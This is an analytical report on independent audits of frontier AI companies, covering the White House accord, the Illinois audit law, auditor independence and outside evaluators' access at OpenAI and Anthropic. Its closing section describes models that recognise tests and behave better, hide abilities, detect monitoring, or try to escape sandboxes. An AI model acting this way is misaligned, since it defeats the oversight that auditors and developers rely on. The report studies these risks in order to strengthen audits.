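President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September. In its audit clause, the companies promise to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether their controls, monitoring and detection systems work as intended. They did not choose a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, but agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* notes that it is not legally enforceable, although governments could later turn its measures into law.

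Only the Illinois audits are legally required. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that they apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. From 1 January 2028, each company must have an independent third party audit its compliance every year. The company must publish a summary within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the report, with suitable redactions. Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither California nor New York requires such audits.

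The bill that lawmakers passed allowed the attorney general to seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. That is about 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a large developer would probably fear the publicity more than the penalty.

The Act calls for audits that follow generally accepted standards and best practices. TechNet, an industry association, objected that no national standards exist for such judgements. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, which addresses the supply of auditors but not TechNet's objection about standards. Brundage and colleagues also find no criteria for frontier AI that are both accepted and sufficiently detailed.

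Without such criteria, auditors will mainly check whether a company follows the safety framework it wrote itself. The Act lists the topics the framework must cover, but a company can still set itself requirements that are easy to meet on each topic, as whoever writes a security target can.

Developers may set the criteria themselves. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027. Brundage and colleagues would prefer a non-profit body that supervises the auditors, can withdraw their accreditation, and needs government approval for its standards.

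### Who pays the auditor

An AI auditor chosen and paid by the developer would have the same reason to be lenient as a Common Criteria laboratory. Brundage and colleagues write that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They also think that making the fee independent of the result is not enough, because the auditor may still hope for a second contract.

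Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers. They recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that auditing firms keep audits apart from consulting and avoid depending on a single client. In other fields, regulators often limit the fees from one client to 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual total. An auditor whose only clients were the six companies in the White House accord would get nearly 17 per cent of its fees from each even if all paid the same, and Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit.

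The strongest safeguard is payment by someone other than the audited company, but it becomes mandatory only at AAL-3, which is not yet feasible. At the levels companies can use now, the developer may still pay the auditor. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the developer also hires the auditor under the Illinois Act. The Act bars each from having a financial interest in the other, but it presumably allows an ordinary fee. A state could instead charge every developer a levy and assign the auditors itself.

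Goodfire, one of four assessors that OpenAI named in November 2026, shows how the roles of assessor and consultant can overlap. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make models safer, but under the proposed rules it would count as consulting.

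### Access and skill

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to follow Anthropic in opening the company to outside evaluators, who would have "employee-like access". CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a smaller arrangement that OpenAI tried in July and August. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has repaired the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. The public received a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

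The agreements of 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire allow more time but remain narrow. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings and explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But it can use information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

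Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replies in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to give them more access over time. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check is central to AAL-2, so Apollo's assessment may not qualify as an AAL-2 audit, even though its four months may be long enough for one.

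Anthropic's agreement with METR in October gave METR's staff access to offices, hardware and internal tools, but not to the models' architectures, or basic designs. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic considered the risk of leaks too high. The exclusion is a serious gap because new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. Three OpenAI researchers raised that concern internally before the company fired them. OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute.

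Brundage and colleagues propose protecting such secrets by letting a few members of the audit team view them on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. If a company refuses access without adequate reason, auditors should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. They can do this only if the contract allows the report to mention the refusal.

A shortage of skilled auditors is a separate limit, because auditors need to understand AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and few people know all four. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists, with an accreditation programme to maintain quality as the field grows. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that human attention is already scarce. Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't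 look independent at all* (2026) that three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

### When a model behaves differently under test

A model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide an ability that would delay its release. Running more tests does not solve this. Suppose 30,000 tests produce no harmful act, which would normally support a claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate of harmful acts is below 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only 3,000 tests measure its ordinary conduct, and the limit rises to 1 in 1,000. Nobody knows the share of tests a model recognises, so the auditor cannot simply correct for it.

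Brundage and colleagues say companies should not view or train on an auditor's private tests without consent. The auditor can plant distinctive text in the tests to check later whether a model was trained on them. They also want auditors to make tests resemble real use, try hard to bring out hidden abilities, and check that the model they tested is the one the company runs. At AAL-2, auditors would use access to the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and at AAL-3 they would continuously monitor the model's real behaviour.

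These measures help most against a company that trains its model to pass the test. They are less effective against a model that can recognise tests it has never seen, because methods for reading intentions from a model's internals are still immature. Auditors can observe real use instead of running artificial tests, but a model may also detect the monitoring, and auditors learn of a harmful act only after it has happened. Whatever the level of the audit, I would treat a claim that a model has no hidden harmful tendencies as provisional.

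Claims about containment are easier to defend, since a missing network connection stays missing however the model behaves. OpenAI tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to escape from their sandboxes. If those models held back, the sandboxes would look stronger than they are, so the auditor should also use human testers and models from another developer.
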